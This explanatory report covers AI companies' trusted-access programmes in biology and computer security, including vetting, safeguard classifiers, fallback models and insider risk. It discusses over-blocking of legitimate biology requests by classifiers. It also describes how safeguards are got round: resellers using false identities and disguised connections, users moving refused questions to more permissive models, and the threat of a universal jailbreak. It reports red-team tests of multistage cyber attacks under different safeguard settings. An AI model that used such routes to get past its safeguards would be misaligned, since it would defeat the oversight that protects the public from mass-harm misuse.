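# Trusted AI access for verified scientists, and the insider risk it creates

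## Why AI companies give verified experts fuller access

Under trusted access, an AI company gives vetted users some model capabilities that it blocks for the public. These capabilities are mostly in biology, chemistry and computer security, where an answer that helps a vaccine researcher or a network defender could also help someone planning mass harm. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a 2026 Financial Times article syndicated in The Irish Times, three leading developers run such schemes: Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. Some schemes have several tiers, or levels of access, which differ in who may hold them and which safeguards the company relaxes.

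AI companies introduced these schemes because their models became more capable. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its 2025 models tested well below the point where they could help a skilled person with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Claude Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026, can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Both are Anthropic's judgements of its own models. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that scientists have not reached a consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology, and nobody can run the decisive experiment, in which someone builds a weapon with a model's help.

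The risk depends on uplift, which is how much AI adds to what a person could do without it. A model adds little by repeating a fact found in every textbook. But Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, argues that an AI assistant can add more than the internet does, because a website cannot help when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong, and a good assistant can sort reliable information from contradictory information and supply practical know-how that people seldom write down.

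Uplift from AI can lead to a weapon through two channels. In the novice channel, AI helps unskilled people reach a basic capability they could not have reached alone. In the expert channel, it helps skilled people go further or faster. Most public worry concerns novices. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a poll of over a hundred national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Seventy per cent thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years, and they named the lower barrier for less-skilled actors and states as the chief threat. Trusted access mainly concerns the expert channel, where researchers have much less evidence about the size of the uplift.

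### How a request gets blocked

Helen Brandt, a hypothetical virologist, is developing a live vaccine at a vaccine institute. She uploads her latest results to Fable 5 and asks for help planning the next experiments. Before she sees an answer, a safeguard classifier checks her request. This smaller AI system screens the main model's inputs and outputs, and blocks or reroutes any that look risky.

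To build a classifier, Anthropic first writes a set of rules, which it calls a constitution, that separates permitted content from restricted content. Staff then produce training examples that follow the rules, train the classifier on them, and test whether it catches harmful material. The classifier can err by stopping a harmless request (a false positive) or letting a risky one through (a false negative). The company also has to make it withstand jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick it. Because missing a risky request in biology could do far more harm than blocking a harmless one, Anthropic sets the boundary wide and accepts a safety margin, a band of requests that the classifier stops even though they are very probably innocent.

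At launch the margin covered almost all of biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the safeguards as a whole triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes all users, most of whom never ask about viruses. In August 2026 the company rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, and in its own tests biology-related blocks fell by about 85%. The change helped students, doctors and patients asking about lab results, but it did almost nothing for Brandt, because virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted.

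The system falls back to a less capable model instead of refusing her request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, she sees a notice that the model has changed, the answer carries the name of the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays with that model until she switches back. If she switches back, the classifier may well fire again, because the original request is still in the conversation. The classifier also reads her files, search results and stored memory, so a passage in an attached paper can set it off. The system handles requests for offensive computer-security techniques, such as building malware, the same way.

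This hinders working biologists. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of the company American Wetware, who described his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering in May 2026 as "one of frustration". Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

### Why the request alone cannot settle it

Brandt faces this difficulty because most of her field is dual-use research, legitimate work whose results or methods could also be used to cause harm. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic components of a snake venom. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times that the information used to create a bioweapon is also used to create an antidote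 or a vaccine.

Better engineering solves only part of this problem. With more careful training, a classifier can learn to tell a question about a blood test from one about modifying a virus, and the August update shows how much room there was for that kind of improvement. But if Brandt and an attacker send the same words, and the classifier receives nothing else, the company can only block both or answer both.

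The cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 support this. In one, its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about the chikungunya virus. The application presented the work as civilian research, but the company was more concerned because the work was to take place at a military research institute. The company does not know whether anyone meant the research for weapons, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. In another case, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, and the classifiers did not block the request. The account turned out to belong to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers through disguised connections.

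Anthropic observes that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user. A sophisticated one makes the work look like ordinary science, and some of the people doing it may not know its purpose. Anthropic concludes that in highly technical dual-use areas "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities. It sells such a programme, which is a reason for some caution about the word "only". A long record of one account's conversations can reveal much that a single request does not, and Anthropic's own investigators relied on such records. But the records are of little use unless the user can be identified, so vetting is still needed.

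Evaluators have begun to account for the user's identity in their tests. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from SecureBio, a group that assesses biological risk for AI companies, describes a class of prompts that a model should refuse to the general public but answer for verified researchers. In computer security, Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted the same ten simulated multistage operations, five times each, under the safeguard settings for three groups of users. The public settings blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The settings for approved defensive teams blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. The settings for approved attack-simulation teams blocked none, and the model completed 34.

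### From application to approved account

Suppose Brandt's institute applies for access from OpenAI, which publishes its application form. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks for a verifiable identity, proof of affiliation, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institute also attests that it has channels for reporting misconduct, baseline controls on insider risk (such as periodic reviews of who has access and background checks "where appropriate"), and a named person responsible for overseeing the programme. It promises to notify OpenAI of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours.

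The customer in this agreement is the institute. OpenAI assesses the institute, and the institute largely answers for Brandt. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues for this division of labour. It adapts the "know your customer" checks that banks run on their clients and proposes three tiers of access in which research institutions vouch for users, with monitoring of behaviour and outputs as a further check. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in June 2026. He said pharmaceutical companies handle dangerous material all the time under their own protocols, "so we can piggyback on those protocols".

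Some laboratories have strict protocols. In the US, institutes must register to hold select agents, which are pathogens and toxins on a federal list. They may give access to these agents only to people who have passed an FBI background check called a security risk assessment. But a scientist who works only at a computer may never have needed one, and the insider controls in OpenAI's form are, at least initially, boxes that the applicant ticks.

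Once the account is approved, Brandt gets fuller answers. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a related scheme for selected institutions. Under it, the company's models may give more detailed responses in dual-use areas, but the company still blocks material associated with weaponisation and monitors for abuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2, for vetted organisations, and Fable 5.2, for everyone, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse.

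### What vetting does to the risk

An application like this one keeps out nearly everyone the novice channel concerns, because people with no training, no employer in the life sciences and no wish to give their real names will not get through. Those who do get through have laboratories, colleagues, years of practice and a plausible reason for every question they ask. Anyone who misuses the tier will therefore probably be skilled, credentialed and known to the company. The central difficulty of trusted access is that vetting reduces the number of possible attackers but also selects for those who could do the most with the help.

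As an invented example, suppose that a million people ask a public model about biology and that a trusted-access tier admits a thousand of them. If bad intent is equally common in both groups, the tier contains one-thousandth as many people with bad intent. But if a trained virologist is a thousand times as likely as an average user to turn the model's help into a working weapon, the expected harm is the same. Nobody knows the real figures, which depend on expert uplift and on the base rate, meaning how often trusted scientists carry out attacks over a given period.

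How one judges the tier also depends on the alternative. It is much less risky than opening the same capabilities to everyone, but somewhat riskier than blocking everyone, and that added risk has to be weighed against whatever the scientists achieve. Defenders of the tier can add that blocking is unreliable, so refusals hinder rule-abiding scientists most. When Anthropic refused requests from the researchers behind the chikungunya application, the platform they used began sending biology questions to more permissive models from other developers. SecureBio compared 52 models, including open ones, and found that their refusal rates on prompts they should decline to the public spanned more than 90 percentage points.

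Blocking a subject on stronger models can limit the help that even a determined user gets. One researcher spent weeks planning work on avian influenza with Claude, but used two of Anthropic's weakest models because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the subject. Anthropic judged that the researcher got little more than clerical help. An approved account would let such a user work on the subject with the stronger models.

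### Three ways the tier can fail

An impostor may pass the vetting by giving a false identity or employer. Ordinary AI accounts already attract this kind of fraud. Anthropic describes resellers who open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. It also describes a user who posed as a US defence manufacturer and whom it links to a Chinese defence manufacturer. The natural remedy is a credential registry, a shared record that companies can use to check a person's identity, qualifications or clearance.

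A registry would do nothing about an honest member who later decides to do harm. Suppose Brandt fills in the form truthfully, but two years later, after a dismissal or a personal crisis, she decides to do harm. She is then an insider, a person who misuses access that an organisation knowingly gave her. A colleague with genuine credentials who hid a grievance from the start is also an insider. No one can predict Brandt's change from a single check at entry. Employers in other sensitive fields therefore use continuous evaluation, which means repeated or automatic checks after admission, and personnel reliability programmes, which keep assessing the conduct, health and trustworthiness of people in sensitive posts. Anthropic's September report describes no biology case that involved Mythos, the model it reserves for vetted users. This is mild reassurance at best, because few people had access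 to Mythos, and only for a short time.

In the remaining case, Brandt stays honest but someone else uses or directs her access. A thief may take her login. Anthropic reports a case in which criminals stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A sudden change in what an account asks about, or where it connects from, may reveal the theft, and OpenAI's 24-hour rule is meant for such cases. Direction from above is harder to detect. The Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that they were doing basic or defensive science. If they had held approved accounts, they would have given their names, employers and purposes sincerely, and their questions would have matched their jobs.

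## Deciding what a life-science tier unlocks

An impostor, an insider or a thief can misuse only what the approved account unlocks, so how strict the vetting needs to be depends on what the tier contains. A company can build a separate model for vetted users or relax the safeguards on a general one. It can approve a person, an institution or a single project, and it can open every blocked subject in the life sciences or only some of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen differently, and OpenAI's several programmes also differ from one another.

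### A separate model or fewer blocks

OpenAI built a separate model, GPT-Rosalind, optimised for work in chemistry, protein engineering and genomics (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). In April only qualified enterprise customers in the United States could apply for access, but since 11 September eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to apply.

The security case for a separate model is that no jailbreak can extract an ability the public model never acquired, so the company does not have to rely on a classifier to block access to it. But the benefit depends on how much the two models differ. On LABBench2, a benchmark of research tasks such as searching the literature and designing protocols, OpenAI found that Rosalind beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks, a modest lead. OpenAI also tested Rosalind with the gene-therapy company Dyno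 Therapeutics on unpublished RNA sequences. The best of Rosalind's ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th at generating new ones. Because this test compared Rosalind with people, it does not show how far the general model lags behind.

OpenAI also gives everyone a free plugin that connects its general models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. This makes those models useful in biology too, so they still need blocks, and some scientists need a way past them. Trusted Access for Biology Research, the program Brandt's institute applied to, serves that purpose. It covers OpenAI's "mainline" models, and the company refers applicants who need its "most bio-capable models" to GPT-Rosalind instead. A stronger model and looser safeguards are separate benefits, and an applicant could get one without the other.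 Brandt needs to know both how capable Rosalind is and whether it will answer questions about her virus, but OpenAI's announcement covers only its capability.

Anthropic relaxed the safeguards on a general model, launching Mythos 5 this way alongside Fable 5 in June 2026 and keeping the arrangement in September, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. One advantage is that vetted scientists get the company's best coding, data analysis and long-task performance together with the biology. Another is that the company can move the boundary by retraining a small classifier, as it did in August, without changing the large model.

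The drawback is that the public model has all the capabilities vetted users get, and only the safeguards block access to them. According to *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, a note by the advisory firm Forrester for corporate security teams, Anthropic reported at launch that its tests had found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single trick that defeats all the safeguards. If someone found one later, the vetting would protect very little, because an attacker could get Mythos-level answers from Fable without applying for access.

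When a request to Fable is blocked, an Opus model answers it instead, so the arrangement is only as safe as Opus. Anthropic has changed the Opus model more than once. Flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 at launch, according to Forrester, and biology requests went to Opus 5 by August, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. In a protein-design test whose results Anthropic has published, the newer Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, the model reserved for vetted users in September, and 85.1% for its successor, Mythos 5.2.

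These scores show how quickly a fallback model can catch up with a reserved one. They do not reveal a gap in protection, because the public gets Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on. Still, each time the company upgrades the fallback, unvetted users may get better help on the restricted subjects, and vetted scientists gain less from applying. A company that uses a fallback has to test that model for dangerous capabilities as carefully as the one it replaces.

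How much scientists lose without approval depends heavily on their field. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific work that models do largely on their own, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, a difference most scientists would not notice. The company attributes such gaps to tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards.

A drug designer would have more at stake. Molecular design is one of the subjects that Fable passes to Opus, and Anthropic has some of its best results there. The company gave Mythos 5.1 open-source design tools and asked it for proteins that bind to 12 chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Two outside organisations then tested the designs in the laboratory. Anthropic reports that nearly half worked, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15%. The company does not say how Opus would have done on the same targets, so the difference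 between those rates overstates what a drug designer loses because of the block.

### Approving a person, an institution or a project

OpenAI approves institutions. Only selected institutions that already have a service agreement can apply to its Special Access Program, through their account representative. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and how they intend to use the model. Its published principles for GPT-Rosalind are beneficial use, strong governance and safety oversight, and controlled access.

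*Request access*, the form OpenAI used during Rosalind's preview period, explains the principles. Beneficial use means legitimate research with a clear public benefit, such as better treatments or stronger biodefence. The governance requirements largely match those that Brandt's institute attested to for the general models. Controlled access requires an organisation to admit only people with a defined and approved need, give each no more access than the work requires, and withdraw that access promptly when the need ends. The person who submits the form also goes through a government ID check.

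OpenAI thus verifies the identity of one person and relies on the institution for everybody else. One practical advantage is that an institute knows which of its staff are on leave, under investigation or no longer turning up, which an AI company does not. The institute also has money at stake. Under the terms for the general models, a customer must cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties that arise from use of the access credentials in breach of the terms, unless the customer is a government body that the law prevents from agreeing to this. This gives the institute a good reason to supervise Brandt properly, although no institute could cover the damage from a pandemic.

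Institutional approval excludes competent scientists who work alone or in a five-person company, where nobody could plausibly serve as a separate head of insider-threat monitoring. It also gives no protection when the institution itself directs the misuse, since a state laboratory like those of Biopreparat could have produced excellent paperwork on all three principles.

A personal grant would deal with the first weakness. Brandt could take it to her next job, and every request would be tied to one name. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as available to "vetted individuals and organizations", though its short sign-up form, *Claude Mythos access*, offers to notify applicants if their organisation may be eligible. But proof that someone is a scientist is little evidence that anyone is watching their work.

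Anthropic seems to share this view, judging by how it treats scientists it has already verified. In August 2026 it offered researchers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. The head of a research group at a university or non-profit institution verifies their position and can then add lab members. Verification only lowers the price they pay. Biologists and chemists on the plan were limited to Opus models, because Fable still blocked professional biology and drug-development requests.

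Approval by project is the narrowest option. Anthropic reviews projects for its AI for Science programme, which gives researchers up to $50,000 in free credits per project. It considers the team's credentials and the project's scientific merit, and checks that the research could not enable harm. Successful applicants still get no access to non-public models. OpenAI's institutional scheme is partly based on project approval, because a customer may use the access only for the activities described in its approved application.

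If Brandt's institute has described a vaccine project and her account is used to ask about an unrelated toxin, the mismatch gives both the institute and OpenAI a reason to look, even if the same questions would be routine for a toxicologist. A thief who does not know what the project is would be especially likely to ask about something outside it. The limit is much less effective against someone whose project is a cover story, as the grant applications in Anthropic's September cases may have been. It also hinders honest scientists, whose work often changes direction after a surprising result.

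In practice, the applicant's description of its work determines how narrow the limit is. OpenAI may approve uses including vaccine development, genomics, regulatory work, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which usually means assessing a company before investing in it. An institute approved for half of these is in effect approved for biology in general. OpenAI could avoid this by asking for a separate description of any work that needs access to the blocked subjects, and leaving the rest of the institute on ordinary accounts.

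### Which subjects to open

Some subjects should not need a tier. Anthropic's August change to its classifier helped ordinary users, and it also helps whoever runs the tier, because each harmless subject that a classifier wrongly blocks leads more people to apply for approval. Operators who have to admit medical students and anxious patients cannot check anyone very closely.

In September Anthropic specified that the 85% reduction applies to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Research and development requests from working biologists still went to Opus.

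The company has to choose whether to open subjects to these professionals one by one or together. The three that stayed restricted in August were virology, toxicology and molecular design, and many scientists need only one of them. A chemist designing a cancer drug has no use for detailed help with viruses. If her tier opened only molecular design, someone who stole her login would get no more help with viruses than a member of the public. OpenAI already expects institutions to give each user no more access than the work requires, and a company could apply the same rule to subjects.

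Real projects often span several subjects, though. Brandt's vaccine work is virology, but she may also want to redesign a protein and check that her formulation is not toxic. Each boundary between subjects needs its own rules, training examples and tests, and produces new false positives. These are disruptive when a model works alone on a long task. The Next Web reported that users found some sessions stopping partway through while Anthropic was tuning its safeguards.

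Anthropic has grouped the subjects by profession. Under its Life Sciences Verification Program, announced in September, approved users get Mythos with "safeguards designed for professional research and development activities", while Anthropic keeps all other safeguards in place. Brandt's approval would therefore not help her, or anyone who took over her account, to attack computer networks. Security professionals have a separate verification programme.

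OpenAI's Special Access Program also varies the depth of the answer. It promises more detailed responses, which suggests that ordinary users can get less detailed answers on the same subjects. This matches the difference between the novice and expert channels. Extra detail is worth most to trained people, whether they mean well or not, because someone with a doctorate in the field gains little from a general explanation but, unlike a novice, can carry out a detailed one. A tier that adds detail therefore concentrates both its benefit and its risk in the people it admits.

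OpenAI has also begun to unlock capabilities according to their intended use. In May 2026 it announced Rosalind Biodefense for trusted developers building defences against biological threats. According to OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), the approved work includes vaccines and other countermeasures, diagnostics, early warning, response planning and threat assessment. A parallel scheme, Government Trusted Access, is for government partners and focuses on limited missions with authorised users, strong data protection and expert review of the scientific output.

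Defenders have the best claim to fuller access because the public benefits directly if they work faster. They also ask some of the most sensitive questions. A team assessing a threat has to work out what an attacker could do, and a model that helps the team do this well would also help the attacker. Expert review of outputs is valuable here because a second person who understands the answer might notice that a "threat assessment" has become something else. A manager without the training would probably miss this.

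### How the programmes compare

The programmes differ most in how much each company has explained about what approval changes.

| Programme | Who applies | What the company checks | What opens | What stays closed | What its form or announcement leaves unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special Access Program (OpenAI) | Selected institutions with a service agreement | Biosafety, security, intended use | More detailed answers in dual-use areas | Weaponisation and other acute risks | Which subjects count as dual-use |
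| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, research purpose, attested insider controls | General models for approved biology work | Uses outside the approved application | Which blocks OpenAI lifts |
| GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI) | Organisations worldwide since September 2026 | Public benefit, governance, security of access | A specialist life-science model | Use by people the organisation has not approved | Which sensitive subjects the model will answer on |
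| Rosalind Biodefense and Government Trusted Access (OpenAI) | Public-interest institutions and government partners | Mission, expertise, governance, safeguards | Life-science models for defensive work | Dangerous gain-of-function research | How OpenAI recognises such research in use |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Life-science professionals, at first in US organisations | Vetting, with US government involvement in the programme's design | Mythos with safeguards set for professional research | Areas covered by all other safeguards | Eligibility criteria and the exact subjects opened |

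Anthropic's programme has changed fastest. By late August it had enrolled its first participants, and at the start of September Anthropic expected to open enrolment to more scientists soon. With Mythos 5.2, it invites life-science researchers to apply.

The companies may be leaving out some details deliberately, since an impostor could use an exact list of unlocked subjects to see what a false application would gain. But an institute needs to know what the tier unlocks before it can decide which staff should have it. If Brandt's employer believes that the tier only reduces interruptions, it may give accounts to the whole department. A company could give approved institutions the list in confidence and publish only the general categories.

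The companies also have a commercial interest in where the boundary lies. OpenAI sells Rosalind, and consulting firms including McKinsey help customers adopt it. Anthropic sells Mythos and is moving into drug research itself. *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, describes a new laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area and the purchase of the start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. An Anthropic spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life-science work, said the company is "always balancing" faster medicine against the risk of misuse.

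Income from vetted customers gives a company a reason to open more subjects and admit more people. Its own drug programme could give it a reason to refuse a competitor, if one ever applied. Nothing in the Reuters report suggests that either has affected a decision. Still, decisions would be easier to trust if an outside body could examine refusals as well as approvals. The US government's role in Anthropic's programme might become such a check, but the company has described it only as a partnership.

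### Research that no credential should unlock

Even the most permissive of these programmes withholds some help from every user. Vetting reduces the chance that an approved user will cause harm but cannot eliminate it, and for a few kinds of work a single failure could kill a very large number of people. If honest scientists rarely need a model's help with such work, the company loses little by refusing everyone.

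Refusing AI help also doesn't ban the research. A laboratory permitted to do a dangerous experiment can still do it with its own staff, under its existing oversight, only more slowly. The strongest argument against a fixed limit comes from people who study how natural viruses might become more dangerous, because delays in their work could mean vaccines aren't ready in time. But few laboratories do this work, and their staff know the subject thoroughly, so they can manage without a model better than almost anyone else.

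Writing down where the limit lies is harder. One of OpenAI's two approaches, used in the Special Access Program, is to block material associated with weaponisation. Almost everyone would agree with the principle, but this category depends largely on purpose, which a carefully worded request can hide.

In its biodefence plan, OpenAI instead sets limits according to the expected result of the research. The approved uses exclude gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, if it counts as "dangerous" under Executive Order 14292 or a later US framework. The order, which President Trump signed in May 2025, defines "dangerous" work as work that could make an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, with significant consequences for society. OpenAI's exclusion covers every stage from design to troubleshooting, so a user could not get around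 it by planning the experiment unaided and asking for help only when something went wrong. Because the plan is for defenders, the exclusion applies even to research with a good purpose.

A reviewer can apply a limit based on results without guessing the scientist's motives. Such a limit would normally allow Brandt's vaccine work, because she is trying to weaken a virus. But experiments do not always produce the intended result, and an applicant can lie about the result they intend. The orthopoxvirus application in Anthropic's September cases also had the stated aim of weakening a virus.

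Reviewers who apply a definition like this normally see a whole research plan and can question the scientist about it, while a classifier receives only requests and files, often in fragments. An AI company could narrow this gap by asking the institution for the outcome of its own safety review before unlocking virology for a project. The classifier would then only have to determine whether a request belonged to work that experts had already examined. This would not stop a dishonest institution, but a lone insider would have to deceive colleagues as well as the classifier.

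The American definition also has limits as a rule for a whole tier. It covers infectious agents and toxins, so it leaves out most of chemistry, where a model could help design a poisonous compound that no organism makes. For those compounds, OpenAI still relies on the vaguer category of weaponisation. And because the exclusion follows whatever framework the US government adopts next, a change in US policy could alter what a laboratory in another country may ask, even if the model and the laboratory's work stay the same.

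## Giving security professionals fuller access

Computer security is the closest comparison for a life-science tier, because the same companies run schemes in both fields and security professionals, like scientists, send requests that an attacker might send. OpenAI launched its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. SecurityBrief reported that in April OpenAI was expanding it from a limited group to thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. Anthropic started its scheme, Project Glasswing, the same month with about 50 organisations.

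Much everyday security work needs no approval. Anyone can ask the public Claude models to review code, fix known flaws or sort through security alerts. The blocks mainly affect people who have to attack a system to protect it. A penetration tester, for example, breaks into a client's network with the client's permission to find out whether a criminal could do the same. To prove that a flaw matters, the tester may have to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw and that a criminal could also use.

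### What the security tiers open

OpenAI now offers two tiers of access under the name Daybreak, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved users the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level safeguards that screen security requests. The model itself still refuses some requests, such as those to test live business systems. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained to refuse less often and do better at some specialised tasks.

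OpenAI measured how often its models, under each arrangement, answered advanced requests such as linking several exploits together or bypassing a login. Sol answered 1.5% of them with the public safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, so joining Blue barely widens access for the most sensitive work. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available through Daybreak Red, answered 95.0%.

The difference in ability is much smaller, so GPT-5.6-Cyber is valuable largely because it refuses so little. In OpenAI's tests, it was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits but scored worse on finding and reporting flaws, probably because it sometimes wrote shorter reports.

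Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners based on what they protect. In June 2026 it added about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, across more than 15 countries, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That brought the total to about 200, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It wanted to give the partners a head start because it expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months and thought some might release them without safeguards.

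Between April and July, the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. This is a rough measure of the benefit, because Anthropic surveyed only some of the partners and they did not all classify their findings the same way.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for vetted security teams. *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its guide for applicants, describes three tiers.

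| Tier | Who can apply | What opens | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | General models for defensive work, without system-level safeguards | The model still refuses most advanced attack requests |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Specialist models for vulnerability research, exploits and security testing | Authorised work only |
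| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Frequent blocks on multistage attacks |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Authorised simulated attacks and exploit development | At most 75 users |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | At most 25 users |

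Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. But for much offensive work, vetting is almost the only safeguard left under Red Team Access. In the test described earlier, Opus 5.5 succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards and about as often under the Red Team settings, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

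### How individual and organisational checks differ

Suppose Brandt's institute wants help defending its network. Its security team could apply as an organisation. A freelance researcher who looks for flaws in the institute's software could apply as an individual, but that application would go quite differently.

The freelancer has to prove who she is. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID, a description of the work and sometimes a live selfie. OpenAI also checks government ID, using the identity company Persona, and considers signals such as the security of the person's device, according to Biometric Update. Since September 2026 it has required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password useless by itself. Members who don't comply go back to ordinary access.

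These checks are good at stopping impostors and thieves, but a passport doesn't show how someone will use an exploit. Anthropic therefore limits individuals to Defense Access, and aims to decide on their applications within two days. OpenAI also accepts individuals for Daybreak Red, so it relies more on whatever else it learns about them.

An organisation has to prove what it does. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm can show Anthropic an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm must have existed for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and provide a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in an independent register, and usually rejects a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

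The organisation then vouches for its own people by attesting that it carries out background checks. Its administrator can add any member of the testing team named in the application without applying again. A freelancer may therefore have to show Anthropic her passport for the lowest tier, while a tester at an approved firm can get much fuller access on their employer's assurance.

OpenAI also relies on employers, on terms much like those of its biology programme. Its *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* makes the customer responsible for everything anyone does with the approved accounts. When deciding whom to admit, OpenAI considers both the risk and whether the applicant could strengthen security for others.

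Both companies restrict work for outside clients, since a client could otherwise use an approved firm to avoid the vetting. OpenAI forbids members to pass on their access. Anthropic requires separate approval for client work. In the arrangement it calls a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only a finished product, such as a report or corrected code. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk arises when a malicious user can steer the model directly.

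Anthropic also considers whether an organisation might pass capabilities on or come under pressure to share them. It says it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. OpenAI has been more willing to work with governments. According to *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, it supplies security models to NATO's communications agency and to national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland. However, its government terms rule out offensive operations.

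### Peter Williams and the Russian broker

These checks might not have stopped Peter Williams. He had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, before he became an executive at Trenchant, a hacking-tools division of the US defence contractor L3Harris. Over three years he stole at least eight exploit components that his employer meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. He sold them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as one of its customers.

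The broker paid Williams in cryptocurrency, and he spent some of the money on luxury goods, CyberScoop reported. The Justice Department put the contractor's losses at $35 million. A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, along with cryptocurrency and property including a house, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

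Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that Williams says he was suffering from anxiety, burnout, years of depression and financial difficulties when he decided to steal the exploits. A convicted man has reasons to present himself sympathetically, and the luxury goods suggest he wanted more than a way out of trouble. But if his account is even partly true, the warning signs developed long after any hiring check.

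Williams's seniority made him harder to catch. Trenchant promoted him to general manager while the thefts were going on. He also reportedly blamed one of the company's developers for a leak of exploits and fired the developer, according to SecurityWeek. A scheme that relies on an organisation to supervise its users is weakest when the dishonest person runs that supervision. At a firm applying for trusted access, someone in his position could be the one attesting to the background checks.

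An AI company could reduce this weakness by requiring two people from each organisation, one to manage the accounts and another, outside the first person's chain of command, to receive warnings about misuse. Firms too small to do this could get less access.

A capable model could also remove an insider's need to steal from his employer. Williams sold components that belonged to his employer, which the company could in principle protect. A user with Red Team Access might be able to develop a new exploit with the model and sell that instead. Nothing would be missing from the employer's files, and the best evidence might be the AI company's record of the conversation.

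Williams worked on the offensive side of the industry, but people in defensive jobs can be dishonest too. In 2025, US prosecutors brought charges over ransomware attacks against people who had worked in incident response and ransomware negotiation. Defense Access covers incident response, so a rule that admits only defenders would not necessarily exclude such people.

### What carries over to biology

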